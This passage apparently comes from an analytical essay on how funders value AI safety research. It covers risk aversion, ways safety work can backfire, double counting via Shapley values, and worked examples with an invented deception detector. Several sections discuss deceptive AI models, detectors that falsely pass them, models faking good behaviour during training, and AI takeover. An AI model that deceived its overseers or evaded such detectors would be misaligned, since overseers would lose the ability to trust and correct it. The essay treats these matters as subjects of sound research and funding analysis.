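These are expected reductions, after subtracting any harm. Two of Duffy's hypothetical projects differ only in the chance that an effect is good, which is 90% for one and 55% for the other. The first is expected to reduce risk by 1.6 basis points per $1 billion and the second by 0.8, so the lower chance of a good effect halves the expected value. A donor who cares only about expected value would still prefer either project to bed nets.

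### What risk aversion changes

Many people would rather have $40 than a coin flip for $100, even though the coin flip is worth $50 on average. Clatterbuck distinguishes three kinds of risk aversion that matter to donors. Some donors give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes for the world, some dislike the thought that their own money might achieve nothing or do harm, and some avoid bets with unknown probabilities.

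One of the theories that Clatterbuck's team used, risk-weighted expected utility, shows how strongly the second attitude can count against a risky project. The calculation begins with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the chance of doing at least that well. For the small AI project with equal benefit and harm, the outcomes are −*m*, 0 and *m*. The chance of doing no harm is 98.92% and the chance of doing good is 2.52%, so the value is

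$$-m + r(0.9892)\,m + r(0.0252)\,m$$

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is the ordinary expected value of 0.0144*m*. A cautious donor uses a function that shrinks small probabilities more than large ones, such as *p*<sup>1.2</sup> or *p*². A donor using *p*<sup>1.2</sup> would pay about $44 for the coin flip, and one using *p*² would pay $25.

| Size of possible harm | No risk aversion | *p*<sup>1.2</sup> | *p*² |
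|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0252*m* | 0.0121*m* | 0.0006*m* |
| 30% of the benefit | 0.0220*m* | 0.0082*m* | −0.0058*m* |
| Equal to the benefit | 0.0144*m* | −0.0009*m* | −0.0208*m* |

Even the mild risk aversion of the coin-flipper who pays $44 makes the project slightly worse than nothing when harm and benefit are equal. Clatterbuck reports the same pattern in Duffy's results, where projects with a high chance of backfiring quickly became net negative. One user of the 2023 model recorded 154 healthy years saved per $1,000 for the large AI project with no risk aversion, but −56 under the least favourable of the other attitudes to risk. A charity at GiveWell's usual standard scored 21 and never fell below 16.

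Donors who mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes usually favour work on existential risk even more than other donors do, unless the work is likely enough to backfire. Donors who dislike unknown probabilities tend to prefer global health, where researchers have measured the effects. They also have a reason to fund studies that would clarify the odds.

Clatterbuck tentatively rated AI governance and evaluations as fairly safe under all three attitudes, a pause in AI development as somewhat riskier because malicious developers might use it to get ahead, and building new abilities for AI agents as riskier still. Clatterbuck told the audience to treat these ratings with caution. The first is open to question, since an evaluation can do harm by passing a dangerous system.

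### How safety research could do harm

The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers helped develop it as a first step towards alignment, and AI companies used it to make chatbots more useful to customers. Critics argue that this brought money and attention to AI, leaving less time to solve the harder problems.

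Even a small loss of time could outweigh a method's benefits. In Stein-Perlman's illustration, a year of work by AI safety nonprofits cuts the risk of takeover by 80 basis points. If advanced AI arrives a month sooner and the nonprofits lose a month of work, the risk is 6.7 basis points higher. A safety method that directly cuts the risk by 2 basis points would therefore do more harm than good if it brought advanced AI forward by more than about nine days.

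Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, defended the research in a 2023 assessment. He argued that researchers needed to get simple methods working before they could study harder problems, such as how to supervise systems that people cannot reliably judge. He also argued that companies would have adopted RLHF eventually, and that without it they could have made their products nearly as useful by training models to imitate good answers. If the lack of RLHF had held products back, he added, people might have underestimated AI for longer and then faced a more sudden jump. But he did not count all progress on RLHF as progress on alignment.

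The argument about replacement is the strongest of these, because only the extra speed counts as harm. If a company would have found an equally profitable method a week later, publishing the first one speeds the company up by at most a week. But by the same reasoning, the method's safety value is also small if someone else would soon have developed it anyway. Counting the whole benefit but only the counterfactual harm therefore overstates the research's value.

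Safety researchers can also speed up AI by warning about it. *Thresholds* suggests that warnings about powerful AI may persuade less scrupulous people to build it. It notes that people from the rationality community, an online movement interested in AI risk, were involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success then attracted imitators. One possible answer it gives is that AI is now so prominent that more warnings will make little difference. This is a good reason to worry less about new work, but it doesn't address whether the field did more harm than good in the past. Another is to fund only areas that seem unlikely to do harm, such as the study of models' internal computations, though even these can draw attention to AI.

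False reassurance can raise the risk even if the speed of development does not change. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is deceptive, and will release the model only if that chance falls below 2%. It uses a detector that never flags an honest model and, the company believes, catches 90% of deceptive ones. If the model passes, the company calculates that the chance of deception is 1.1% and releases it. But if the detector catches only 60%, the actual chance is 4.3%. The company would have held the model back if it had known this, or if it had had no detector.

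A study that reveals the detector's real accuracy would prevent this mistake, so showing that a safety method is weak can be more valuable than producing another method. The size of the harm also depends on the company's rule. A company that would have released the model without any test does no worse by using a weak detector, as long as it keeps its other precautions.

Safety research can do harm without affecting AI development if it takes people away from better work. A grant that moves a researcher from work worth 3 basis points to work worth 1 has a value of −2 basis points, even though the new work is useful. One reader of Hassan's post thought that work on current models might be crowding out more important long-term research. Another thought that even worthless research does harm because it uses up attention. Quality-adjusted research years can reflect this loss because they subtract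 the value of what people would have done otherwise, but they give no negative weight to work that makes a catastrophe more likely.

### The climb to Armageddon

Safety research might also do harm by working for a while and then failing. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne compare AI development to a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so it could turn a broken ankle into a fatal accident.

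Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A serious failure will happen. They suggest counting any event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, people should not make AI safer. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not become more dangerous over time.

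An optimist can reject the first premise. A serious failure is certain to happen eventually if its chance stays at 10% a year, but if the chance starts at 10% and halves every year, the total chance of a failure is only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety depends on fallible people, rules and devices, which limits how reliable it can be. They also argue that each further step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, while destruction needs no precision. If safety and danger grow together, a brief imbalance late in the process could be disastrous. These are good reasons to doubt that the chance will halve every year, but they do not show that failure is certain.

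Another reply is to limit the damage instead of preventing the failure, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some such measures are worthwhile, but they think the same fallible people would have to operate them, and that some harms, such as deaths, cannot be undone. They concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea, since they make a fall less likely and let the climber slow herself if she slips.

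The second and third premises concern only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack fifteen times as deadly, but it reduces total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000. If nothing can stop the later attacks, saving the village is clearly right.

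They reply that the loss of the village might lead the town to protect itself. Letting the village burn would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of losing both the town and the city by more than 2,000/430,000, or only about half a percentage point. So anyone who thinks a moderate AI disaster would lead governments to prevent a much larger one should take the argument seriously. But AI companies might carry on after a disaster, whereas the climb ends when the climber falls. If they did carry on, the early failure would only add to the deaths.

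The third premise fits some kinds of safety research better than others. Training that hides a model's bad behaviour may postpone the first serious failure until the model is more capable. A laboratory test that reveals the behaviour could provide the same warning as a serious failure, without 10,000 deaths. However, Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AI that seems safe will attract more money and so arrive sooner. A company that publishes good test results could have the same effect.

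### Futures worse than extinction

Even a project that reduces the risk of extinction can do harm if some of the futures it makes possible are worse than extinction. Clatterbuck's examples include a lasting AI dictatorship, the mistreatment of huge numbers of digital minds, and the growth of factory farming. Donors who most want to avoid the worst outcome should perhaps worry about these futures first. Rethink Priorities' 2023 model leaves them out and treats future beings' welfare as the same as ours.

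Suppose alignment research makes AI obey its operators and so reduces the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Of that point, 0.8 goes to good futures and 0.2 to a permanent tyranny. If the tyranny is as bad as a good future is good, the net gain is equivalent to raising the chance of a good future by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. If the tyranny is four times as bad, the net gain is zero, and if it is worse still, the research does net harm.

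Alignment research can also prevent terrible futures, because people who can choose an AI system's goals can make it refuse to serve a tyrant. Some donors who worry that alignment research could lead to terrible futures prefer research on cooperation between AI systems, which might prevent destructive conflicts even if people lose control. A scale that measures only basis points of extinction risk doesn't capture whether research helps or stops a tyrant.

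### Can anyone estimate the chance of harm?

All of these calculations need a probability that the research does more good than harm. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that ignorance about distant effects comes in two forms. She called one of them simple cluelessness. For example, helping someone across a road may slightly change when people meet and which children they have, with enormous consequences over the centuries. But we have no reason to expect those consequences to be bad rather than good, so the two possibilities cancel.

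Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. Safety research seems to fit this description. For example, people can explain how RLHF gave companies useful experience with alignment and also how it hastened the arrival of dangerous systems. We can't assume that these effects cancel out just because nobody can measure them.

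Andreas Mogensen developed the problem further in 2021 by considering people whose evidence supports a range of probabilities instead of one. Under a cautious rule, they reject an option only if another has a higher expected value at every probability in the range. Suppose a funder thinks the chance that a small AI project's effect is good lies anywhere from 40% to 80%. If the possible benefit and harm are equally large, the project's expected value ranges from −0.0072*m* to 0.0216*m*, so the funder may either support the project or refuse it under this rule.

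The difficulty remains when a funder compares similar projects. Taking the ratio of two projects cancels shared doubt about the size of an effect, but not shared doubt about its sign. Suppose one detector experiment would have twice as much influence on AI companies as another. The first is twice as valuable if such influence tends to do good, but twice as damaging if it tends to do harm, which reverses the ranking.

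The case for using a best guess anyway is that refusing a grant is also a choice. A funder who turns down every project that might do harm is relying on an unwritten judgement about the odds. If the funder writes down a guess of 70%, critics can at least say which mechanism it underestimates, and the funder can work out how wrong it would have to be to change the decision. If the benefit and harm would be equal in size, the project has positive expected value when the chance of a good effect is above 50%, though that chance would need to be higher to beat another use of the money.

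But a precise guess can give false confidence. Rethink Priorities warns that a probability distribution may just replace ignorance with a "somewhat arbitrary" set of numbers. Clatterbuck became more averse to unknown probabilities while working on these comparisons, because the estimated value depended so much on whether the chance of making a difference was one in 100,000, one in a million or one in a billion.

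A guess about the sign may be most useful for deciding how much to spend on checking it. If the funder of the small project could learn in advance whether its effect would be good, they would go ahead only if it was. The expected value would rise from 0.0144*m* to 0.0252*m*, so the information would be worth 0.0108*m*, or three quarters of the project's current expected value. No study could settle the question completely, but a funder could investigate how soon companies adopted earlier safety methods, whether those methods brought releases forward, and what other precautions the companies dropped.

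## Double counting when projects claim the same risk reduction

Even if every project in a portfolio does good, the portfolio can be worth much less than the sum of the projects' estimated values. Two projects may need each other or prevent the same disasters. A funder who adds up estimates that are correct for each project separately will then get the wrong total.

### Contributions that need each other

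Suppose a theorist works out how to detect deception in AI models, and an engineer turns the theory into a working tool. Together they cut existential risk by 1 percentage point. The theory reduces no risk without the tool, and nobody could have built the tool without the theory. If either person had done something else, the risk would be 1 point higher, so each has a counterfactual value of 1 point. Adding these values gives 2 points, twice the actual reduction.

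Both claims are true. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* explains that one compares the actual world with a world that lacks only the theorist, and the other compares it with a world that lacks only the engineer. What they achieved together is the difference between the actual world and a world that lacks both, which is 1 point.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they divide a disease among its causes. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, studied deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan. They attributed 19.7% to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing betel quid (a stimulant) alone, and 27.1% to the two habits acting together. Eliminating smoking would therefore prevent 46.8% of the deaths, and eliminating betel quid would prevent 45.6%. The sum of these figures, 92.4%, counts the 27.1% twice, and eliminating both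 habits would prevent only 65.3% of the deaths.

### Safeguards that overlap

Suppose the risk is 10% and two independent safeguards would each halve it. Either one alone is worth 5 percentage points. With both in place, the second halves the 5% that the first leaves, so the risk falls to 2.5% and the pair is worth 7.5 points, not 10.

Adding counterfactual values instead undercounts the reduction here. With both safeguards in place, losing either one would raise the risk from 2.5% to 5%, so each has a counterfactual value of 2.5 percentage points. These add up to 5 points, so 2.5 points of the 7.5-point reduction are credited to neither safeguard.

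The size of the overlap depends on whether the safeguards fail in the same cases.

| Disasters that the two safeguards prevent | Value of the pair | Value of adding the second |
|---|---|---|
| The same half | 5 points | 0 |
| Independent halves | 7.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Opposite halves | 10 points | 5 points |

In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) point out that if ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. They compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, and judged that RLHF, a version of it that uses feedback from AI, and the training of strong models by weaker supervisors shared almost all their weaknesses. For example, all three could fail if a model learned early on to fake good behaviour.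 These judgements are theoretical, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory, but they give a funder reason to doubt that the benefits of improving all three would add up.

Overlap can also change how projects rank. Suppose a company already has a safeguard that halves a 10% risk of disaster. Project B would prevent the same disasters as the safeguard, while project C would prevent only 30% of disasters, but independently of the safeguard. Alone, B would cut the risk by 5 percentage points and C by 3. With the safeguard already in place, B would cut it by nothing and C by 1.5. Dung and Mai accordingly recommend that researchers often favour a less reliable technique if it fails in different conditions from the others.

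### Stages of one chain

A funder pays for a training programme that trains a researcher. The researcher develops a method, and a laboratory adopts it, which cuts risk by 1 point. If the funder, programme, researcher and laboratory were all necessary, each can be credited with the whole point, and the credits add up to 4 points.

This is the same double counting as with the theorist and the engineer, but it is harder to notice because each organisation writes its own report, perhaps years apart and in a different unit. A funder who credits the programme with research years and the researcher with basis points has counted the same work twice.

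*Triple counting impact in EA* (Joey, 2018) gives an example from fundraising. Four charities each spend $500 on activities that lead the same person to donate $1,000. Each reports that it raised $2 for every $1 it spent, but together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

A reader from 80,000 Hours replied that cases this bad are uncommon, because few organisations are indispensable. 80,000 Hours rarely claims more than 30% of the value of a career change. It usually assumes that the person would have made the same change eventually, and counts only the time saved. This is a sensible way to estimate counterfactual value, and it makes double counting less severe, but it does not ensure that the claims add up to the total value.

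### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, does ensure this. It imagines the contributors joining one at a time, records how much each adds on joining, and averages over every possible order. For contributor *i* among *n*, it is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left[v(B \cup \{i\}) - v(B)\right]$$

Here *B* is the group that joined before *i*, and *v* is what a group achieves on its own.

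The theorist adds nothing when joining first and 1 point when joining second, for an average of 0.5 points. The engineer also gets 0.5. Each of the independent safeguards adds 5 points when it joins first and 2.5 when it joins second, so each gets 3.75, which adds up to the correct total of 7.5. In the chain, a stage adds the full point only when it joins last, which happens in a quarter of the orders, so each stage gets 0.25.

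Sempere (2019) argues in *Shapley values* that the Shapley value is a better measure of impact than counterfactual value. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so each has a counterfactual value of zero but a Shapley value of half the total. Similarly, if ten people each release a copy of a dangerous AI model and the first copy does all the damage, none makes a counterfactual difference, but the Shapley value assigns each a tenth of the blame.

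Sempere's main argument is that double counting can lead funders to coordinate on the worse option. In the example, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If both expect to claim all 15 units, they prefer the joint project, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. With Shapley values, each would get 7.5 units of credit for the joint project, so they would choose the separate ones.

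One weakness is that the answer depends on who counts as a separate contributor. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that persuade 500,000 more people to use a government's vaccination service. For the same programme, the charity's cost per vaccination is $0.40 if the government counts as one contributor, but $2.20 if it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary. A project that relies on one large laboratory could similarly look better or worse depending on whether the funder counts the laboratory as one contributor or counts each department separately.

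The calculation also needs the value of every possible group. Epidemiologists use the same averaging to divide disease among risk factors. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, applied it to ten risk factors for stroke. They sampled orders at random because ten factors have 3.6 million possible orders, and they recommended sampling at least 1,000. They had data from patients in 32 countries, whereas nobody can observe how much existential risk there would be without each combination of funders, programmes and researchers.

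*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* therefore suggests the shortcut of dividing a claim by the number of people or steps needed. This gives the right answer for the theorist and engineer (1/2) and for the chain (1/4). It fails for the overlapping safeguards, where halving each 5-point claim gives a total of 5 points instead of the correct 7.5.

The equal-split shortcut also fails when some contributors are easy to replace. Suppose a job is worth 100 units and seven equally good people apply. The employer's Shapley value is 87.5 and each applicant's is about 1.8, so an equal split would give the applicants far too much. (Sempere's essay gives 85.7 and 2.4, the figures for six applicants.) A funder also shouldn't use the shortcut on claims that already allow for replaceability. If the claim for each of the four stages in the chain is only 30% of the point, the claims add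 up to 1.2 points, and dividing by four would leave just 0.3.

### When to use counterfactual value

Dividing credit among contributors can lead to bad decisions. Carter's *Dilemmas* retells a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hundred people will die unless you and three others all join a rescue, but you could instead save fifty other people on your own. Your quarter of the credit for the joint rescue would be 25 lives, so if you maximised your share you would leave to save the fifty, and fifty people would be saved instead of a hundred.

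Research funders can make the same mistake. Suppose the theorist has already finished, and a funder can pay for either the engineer's tool or an unrelated project at the same cost. The tool would now cut risk by 1 point, and the unrelated project would cut it by 0.7 points. The funder should choose the tool, even though the engineer's Shapley value is only 0.5.

A single decision-maker should therefore use counterfactual value when other people's contributions are already settled or will not change in response to the decision. Supporters of the Shapley value can accept this because, as Sempere notes, the two measures are the same when there is only one contributor. Here the theorist's work is treated as fixed, which leaves the funder as the only contributor.

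Shapley values can mislead even before anyone has decided what to do. A reader of *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* imagined three teams that could each try to solve the same problem. Each attempt costs 2 units and has a 50% chance of working. The first success is worth 8 units, and a second adds nothing.

| Teams that try | Expected benefit | Cost | Net value |
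|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

With three teams, each team's share of the net value is a third of a unit. Because that share is positive, all three would go ahead, even though the third attempt costs 2 units and adds only 1. This undermines Sempere's informal proof that people who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will produce the best total result. Sempere's post originally presented the Shapley value as the right way to think about cooperation, but Sempere conceded in the comments that it was the wrong tool for choosing what to fund.

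### Where counterfactual value fails

A funder can't find the value of a portfolio by adding up the counterfactual values of its grants. One of Joey's readers describes two organisations that each spend $6 and together raise $10, but can raise nothing alone. Either grant looks worthwhile if the other is certain, since $6 brings in $10, but a donor who pays for both spends $12 to raise $10. That donor should compare the whole portfolio with funding neither organisation.

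Paying by counterfactual value also gives the wrong amounts when a funder offers prizes for past results. If the prize is $1 million per point of risk reduction, the theorist and the engineer would together get $2 million for a result worth $1 million to the funder, while Newton and Leibniz would get nothing. With Shapley values, the funder would pay for each result once. But that could encourage waste, since a researcher who knew that a rival was about to succeed could still earn half the prize by duplicating the work.

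Several funders who decide at the same time face a harder problem. Suppose each of Parfit's four rescuers could save fifty people alone. Separately they would save 200 people, but together only 100. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) replies that careful counterfactual reasoning still works. If the others will join the rescue whatever you do, you should join too, because leaving would save 50 people instead of 100. (The essay says 100 instead of 200, but the conclusion is the same.)

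That is good advice for each rescuer, but it can leave the group stuck with the worse plan, because once all four expect the others to join, nobody can improve the result by leaving alone. The best solution is for them to talk to each other. If they share the same goal, they can then choose as one decision-maker and compare 200 with 100 directly. Funders who can't do this can at least compare Shapley values (25 for joining, 50 for working alone) to see that the joint project may be a poor use of their combined resources.

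### Checking claims against the total risk

A simple test of any set of estimates is whether the projects' combined risk reduction, after allowing for overlaps, is no greater than the risk that would exist without the projects.

Suppose twenty projects each claim to cut a 10% risk by 1 point. The claims add up to 20 points, twice the total risk, so some must overlap or be wrong. If the projects are independent, each removes a tenth of whatever risk is left, and all twenty together reduce it by 8.8 points, to 10% × 0.9<sup>20</sup> = 1.2%. A funder who doesn't believe the projects would bring the risk down that far should conclude that the individual claims are too high or that the projects overlap more than independent ones would.

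Lee and Wu make the same correction for deaths from oesophageal cancer. The published shares of deaths attributed to five risk factors, including smoking and alcohol, add up to 115.8%. If the factors are independent and multiply each other's effects, together they account for 74.6% of deaths.

A total above 100% shows only that the shares should not be added, not that any single share is wrong. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, points out that shares calculated one at a time usually add up to more than 100%, because removing any one of several necessary causes prevents the disease.

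Passing the test doesn't rule out double counting either. The Taiwanese figures added up to 92.4%, below 100% but far above the true 65.3%. The theorist's and engineer's 2 points also fit easily within a 10% risk. To catch such cases, a funder has to ask what would have happened if neither project had existed.

### Why research findings are especially exposed

Because findings are easy to copy, a second team that discovers the same flaw in a deception detector adds only confidence in the result, whereas a second bed net protects another child.

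The earlier example of a funder choosing between two programmes shows how large this effect can be. Programme A was worth 4 basis points, and an experiment on the less certain programme B that was right 80% of the time was worth 0.88. Suppose two teams each run such an experiment, with independent errors. The funder switches to B only if it passes both, which has a 22% chance of happening and raises B's expected value to 8.7. Together the experiments are worth 0.22 × (8.7 − 4) ≈ 1.04 basis points, less than the 1.76 you get by adding their separate values, and the second adds only 0.16 to the first.

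Weaker experiments on the same question can instead depend on each other for their value. The experiment that was right 60% of the time was worth nothing on its own, but passes from two independent experiments of this kind would raise B's expected value to 4.9, which is more than A's. Together the two experiments are worth 0.2 basis points, and each team can truthfully claim all of it, because the other team's experiment would be worth nothing alone.

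Research also depends on work that nobody has done yet. A dataset of deceptive answers may be useless until someone invents a method that learns from it, so a funder often can't know how many contributors will eventually share the credit. A better way to choose the next experiment is to ask how much it would add to the results the funder expects without it.

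## Two experiments valued on every scale

Two invented experiments make it easier to see how much the choice of scale matters. Each costs $300,000 and takes one researcher a year.

Experiment A tests whether a method for detecting deception in AI models still works on larger models. It has a 30% chance of success. If it succeeds, there is a 10% chance that a developer adopts the method, which would cut the risk of an AI takeover by 1 basis point. The expected cut is 0.3 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.03 basis points, or 3 microdooms, at a cost of $10 million per basis point.

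Experiment B tests a way to make AI advisers less likely to flatter the officials who use them. It doesn't change the risk of takeover, but on average it would make futures without a takeover 0.0004% better.

Nobody measured these numbers, but A's effect is in line with the 1.6 microdooms per researcher per year implied by Stein-Perlman's figures in *My cost effectiveness unit*.

### What experiment A is worth in money

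| Price per basis point | Where the price comes from | Value of A |
|---|---|---|
| $5.4 million | Sempere's lower threshold | $162,000 |
| $26.7 million | Sempere's benchmark, the AI safety community | $801,000 |
| $100 million | Zhang's bar for funding | $3 million |
| $1 billion | The price at which Zhang leans against funding | $30 million |
| $3.2 billion | 8 billion lives at $4,000 each | $96 million |
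| $8 trillion | 8 billion lives at $10 million each | $240 billion |

The highest value is about 1.5 million times the lowest, although A's effect is the same in every row.

The last two rows assume that a takeover would kill everyone, so A saves an expected 24,000 lives at $12.50 each. The rows differ by a factor of 2,500 because one uses the cost of saving a life through GiveWell's charities and the other uses Jones's value of a life. Jones's value doesn't help in choosing between safety experiments, because at that value A would pass even if it were 800,000 times less effective.

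At Sempere's lower threshold of $5.4 million, A is worth about half of what it costs. That is no reason to reject A, because *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* uses this threshold to identify projects that funders should support enthusiastically. Sempere also gives a range of $1.49 million to $13.2 million for the threshold, which includes A's $10 million. The threshold rises in proportion to the money available, so if donors' funds doubled, it would reach $10.8 million and A would pass.

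Whether A passes Sempere's benchmark is less clear than the table suggests. A passes at the median price of $26.7 million. But on average, which matters more for a fixed budget than the median does, $1 million spent on the AI safety community buys 0.136 basis points, compared with 0.1 for experiments like A, so A narrowly fails. If extra money achieves only a seventh as much as past spending, as a logarithmic curve implies, A is about five times better than the benchmark.

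A easily meets Zhang's price of $100 million per basis point, but Zhang also wanted the estimate to be "resilient". In the comments on *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021), a reader asked whether Zhang would pay $100,000 for a thousandth of a basis point, which is the same rate, and Zhang agreed on that condition. Zhang's example was a cheap way to avert a tenth of the risk from asteroids, which someone could carry out with little oversight and negligible risk of harm. The estimate for A is much less resilient than the one in the asteroid example, because it depends on how an untested detector performs and on what an undecided company does.

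*Thresholds* tells estimators not to worry much about wide ranges, because multiplying many of them "will often produce narrower distributions". For independent factors, the product is more uncertain than any one of them. Suppose each of A's three inputs could be three times too high or too low. By the formula in *My cost effectiveness unit*, the product is uncertain by a factor of 3<sup>√3</sup>, or about 6.7. Multiplying the three extremes would give a factor of 27, and Sempere may have meant that the product's range is narrower than that. With the factor of 6.7, A's price runs from $1.5 million to $67 million per basis point. The whole range is below Zhang's $100 million, but the low end beats Sempere's lower threshold while the high end fails even the median benchmark.

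A funder also needs to check which risk a price refers to. *Thresholds 1*, SoGive's collection of such prices, notes that most respondents seemed to mean one basis point of risk over the century, but that Sempere's answer was for the yearly risk. If yearly risks are small, cutting the risk by one basis point in each of the next 100 years reduces the total by almost 100 basis points. A makes only a single cut, so using a price for 100 years of cuts would overvalue it almost a hundredfold.

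### What the experiments are worth in research years

A year of work by an average scientist counts as 1 quality-adjusted research year (QARY) if A's topic is as relevant as adversarial robustness, and as 10 if it is as relevant as research on trojans. A therefore produces 3.3 or 33 QARYs per $1 million. The MLSS summer course produces 19, so whether A looks better or worse than the course depends only on the relevance weight.

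CAIS might choose a high weight, because *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* argues that work on benchmarks and evaluations is likely to apply to future AI systems even if their design changes. But experiment A is worth running only because nobody knows whether this particular detector will work on those systems.

Because QARYs measure labour, not findings, A's score is the same whether it succeeds or fails. B uses the same amount of labour, so the two experiments score the same unless someone gives their topics different weights. If B's topic has a weight of 5, A scores higher than B if its own topic has a weight of 10, and lower if it has a weight of 1.

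Stein-Perlman's valuation of a safety researcher's year at $10 million has the same limitation. It suggests that $300,000 is a good price for a year of a strong researcher's time, but it doesn't help the researcher choose between spending that year on A or on B.

The funder could also spend the $300,000 on new researchers. The median answer to Scott Alexander's survey implies a value of $125,000 per researcher, so the money would add 2.4 of them. In Jurkovic's logarithmic model, they would avert about 118 microdooms over their careers, 39 times as many as A. In the career calculator from *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, they would avert only 0.15 if the risk is 0.75%, which makes A 20 times better. With the corrected risk of 25%, they would avert about 4.9, which is again more than A. Hassan's mistaken risk figure would therefore have reversed the choice between A and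 new researchers, although it scales the value of every safety career in the calculator equally.

### Where experiment B can win

B is worth nothing on any scale that counts only risk, even under Zhang's definition of existential risk, which is broader than most because it includes any catastrophe that permanently leaves the future with less than half of its potential value. B makes many futures slightly better, but it would count only if it raised one of them above that threshold.

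B has some value on the future-improvement scale. If *P* is the probability of takeover and a future after a takeover is worth nothing, A's gain is 0.0003%/(1 − *P*), while B's is 0.0004% whatever *P* is.

| Probability of takeover | Gain from A | Gain from B | Better experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00033% | 0.0004% | B |
| 25% | 0.0004% | 0.0004% | Tie |
| 40% | 0.0005% | 0.0004% | A |

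A and B tie if the risk is 25%, which is also Samotsvety's estimate. If the risk is 40%, A scores 8.3x and B scores 6.7x on Stein-Perlman's cost-effectiveness scale. Both scores are well above the 1.7x minimum that Stein-Perlman's team sets for nonprofits, so a funder with enough money could pay for both experiments without ranking them.

Both rankings could easily be wrong. Suppose the ratio between the two values is uncertain by a factor of 2.1, as in Stein-Perlman's example of two fairly precise estimates. At *P* = 40%, A looks 1.25 times as good as B, so the chance that A is better is only 58%. At *P* = 10%, the chance that B is better is 57%. Asking experts would hardly help, because most of the researchers in Sempere's first experiment gave ratios that were typically off by a factor of more than two.

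The ranking also depends on what a future after a takeover would be worth. If it is worth a fraction *t* of a future without one, A's value divided by B's is

$$\frac{0.75\,(1-t)}{1-P}$$

At *P* = 40%, the two experiments are equally valuable when *t* is 0.2. Someone who thinks that AI systems in control would achieve 30% of what humanity could should therefore prefer B, while someone who thinks such systems would be worse than nothing should favour A more strongly.

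Misreading a percentage could have the same effect. Forethought's illustrative figures are an 80% chance of survival and surviving futures worth 10% of the best possible. On those figures, adding one percentage point to the quality of surviving futures is worth eight times as much as adding one to the chance of survival. B's 0.0004% is a proportional gain, so it adds only 0.00004 percentage points to the 10%. This raises the future's expected value by 0.000032 points, compared with 0.00003 for A. Someone who misread B's gain as 0.0004 percentage points would think B was more than ten times as good as A.

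A reader of *My cost effectiveness unit* suggested expressing the unit in basis points per $1 billion because the percentages are so small. Stein-Perlman was willing but worried that "points" would suggest an absolute change.

Stein-Perlman also mentions a unit based on odds. One unit is a 51:49 update against takeover, which multiplies the odds of avoiding it by 51/49. This cuts the risk by 0.96 percentage points when the risk is 40%, and by 0.35 points when it is 10%. As *P* falls from 40% to 10%, A's score in this unit rises by a factor of 2.7 while its future-improvement falls by a third, even though A itself hasn't changed. If the funder converts B into the same unit, the ranking at each level of risk is the same as before.

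### Adding the chance of harm

Suppose A also has a 2% overall chance of raising the risk by 1 basis point. Its expected effect falls from 0.03 to 0.01 basis points, a loss of two thirds. At 3% the harm cancels the benefit, and above 3% A is worse than doing nothing.

This could happen through a false pass. There is a 70% chance that the detector does not carry over to larger models. If the experiment wrongly passes such a detector 29% of the time, and a developer is as likely to adopt it as a working one, the chance of harm is 0.7 × 0.29 × 0.1, or about 2%. At a false-pass rate of 43%, A's expected value would be zero.

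A much smaller chance of harm is enough to change the ranking. At *P* = 40%, A ties with B if A's chance of doing harm is 0.6%. A false-pass rate of 10% gives a 0.7% chance of harm, which puts B slightly ahead. If B could also do harm, the funder has to subtract that expected harm too, and may know even less about it.

The basic calculation also leaves out the value of a negative result. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a developer would otherwise rely on the detector without testing it on larger models. If the detector doesn't work, relying on it would raise the risk by 1 basis point, and a negative result would prevent that increase. This adds 0.7 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.035 basis points to A, more than its original value. A could therefore be worth 0.01 or 0.065 basis points, depending on how reliable the test is and what developers would do without it.

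A cautious donor may refuse A even if its expected value is positive. If A has a 2% chance of harm, a donor who would pay only $44 for a 50% chance of $100 values A at about −0.009 basis points under the risk-weighted formula that Clatterbuck's team used.

### Which choices matter

The table shows what happens when a funder changes one choice at a time. Unless a row gives another value, the risk of takeover is 40%, a future after a takeover is worth nothing, and neither experiment does harm.

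| Choice | A | B | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microdooms instead of basis points | 0.03 becomes 3 | 0 | Rescales |
| $10 billion per 1% as the reference instead of $5 billion | 8.3x becomes 16.7x | 6.7x becomes 13.3x | Rescales |
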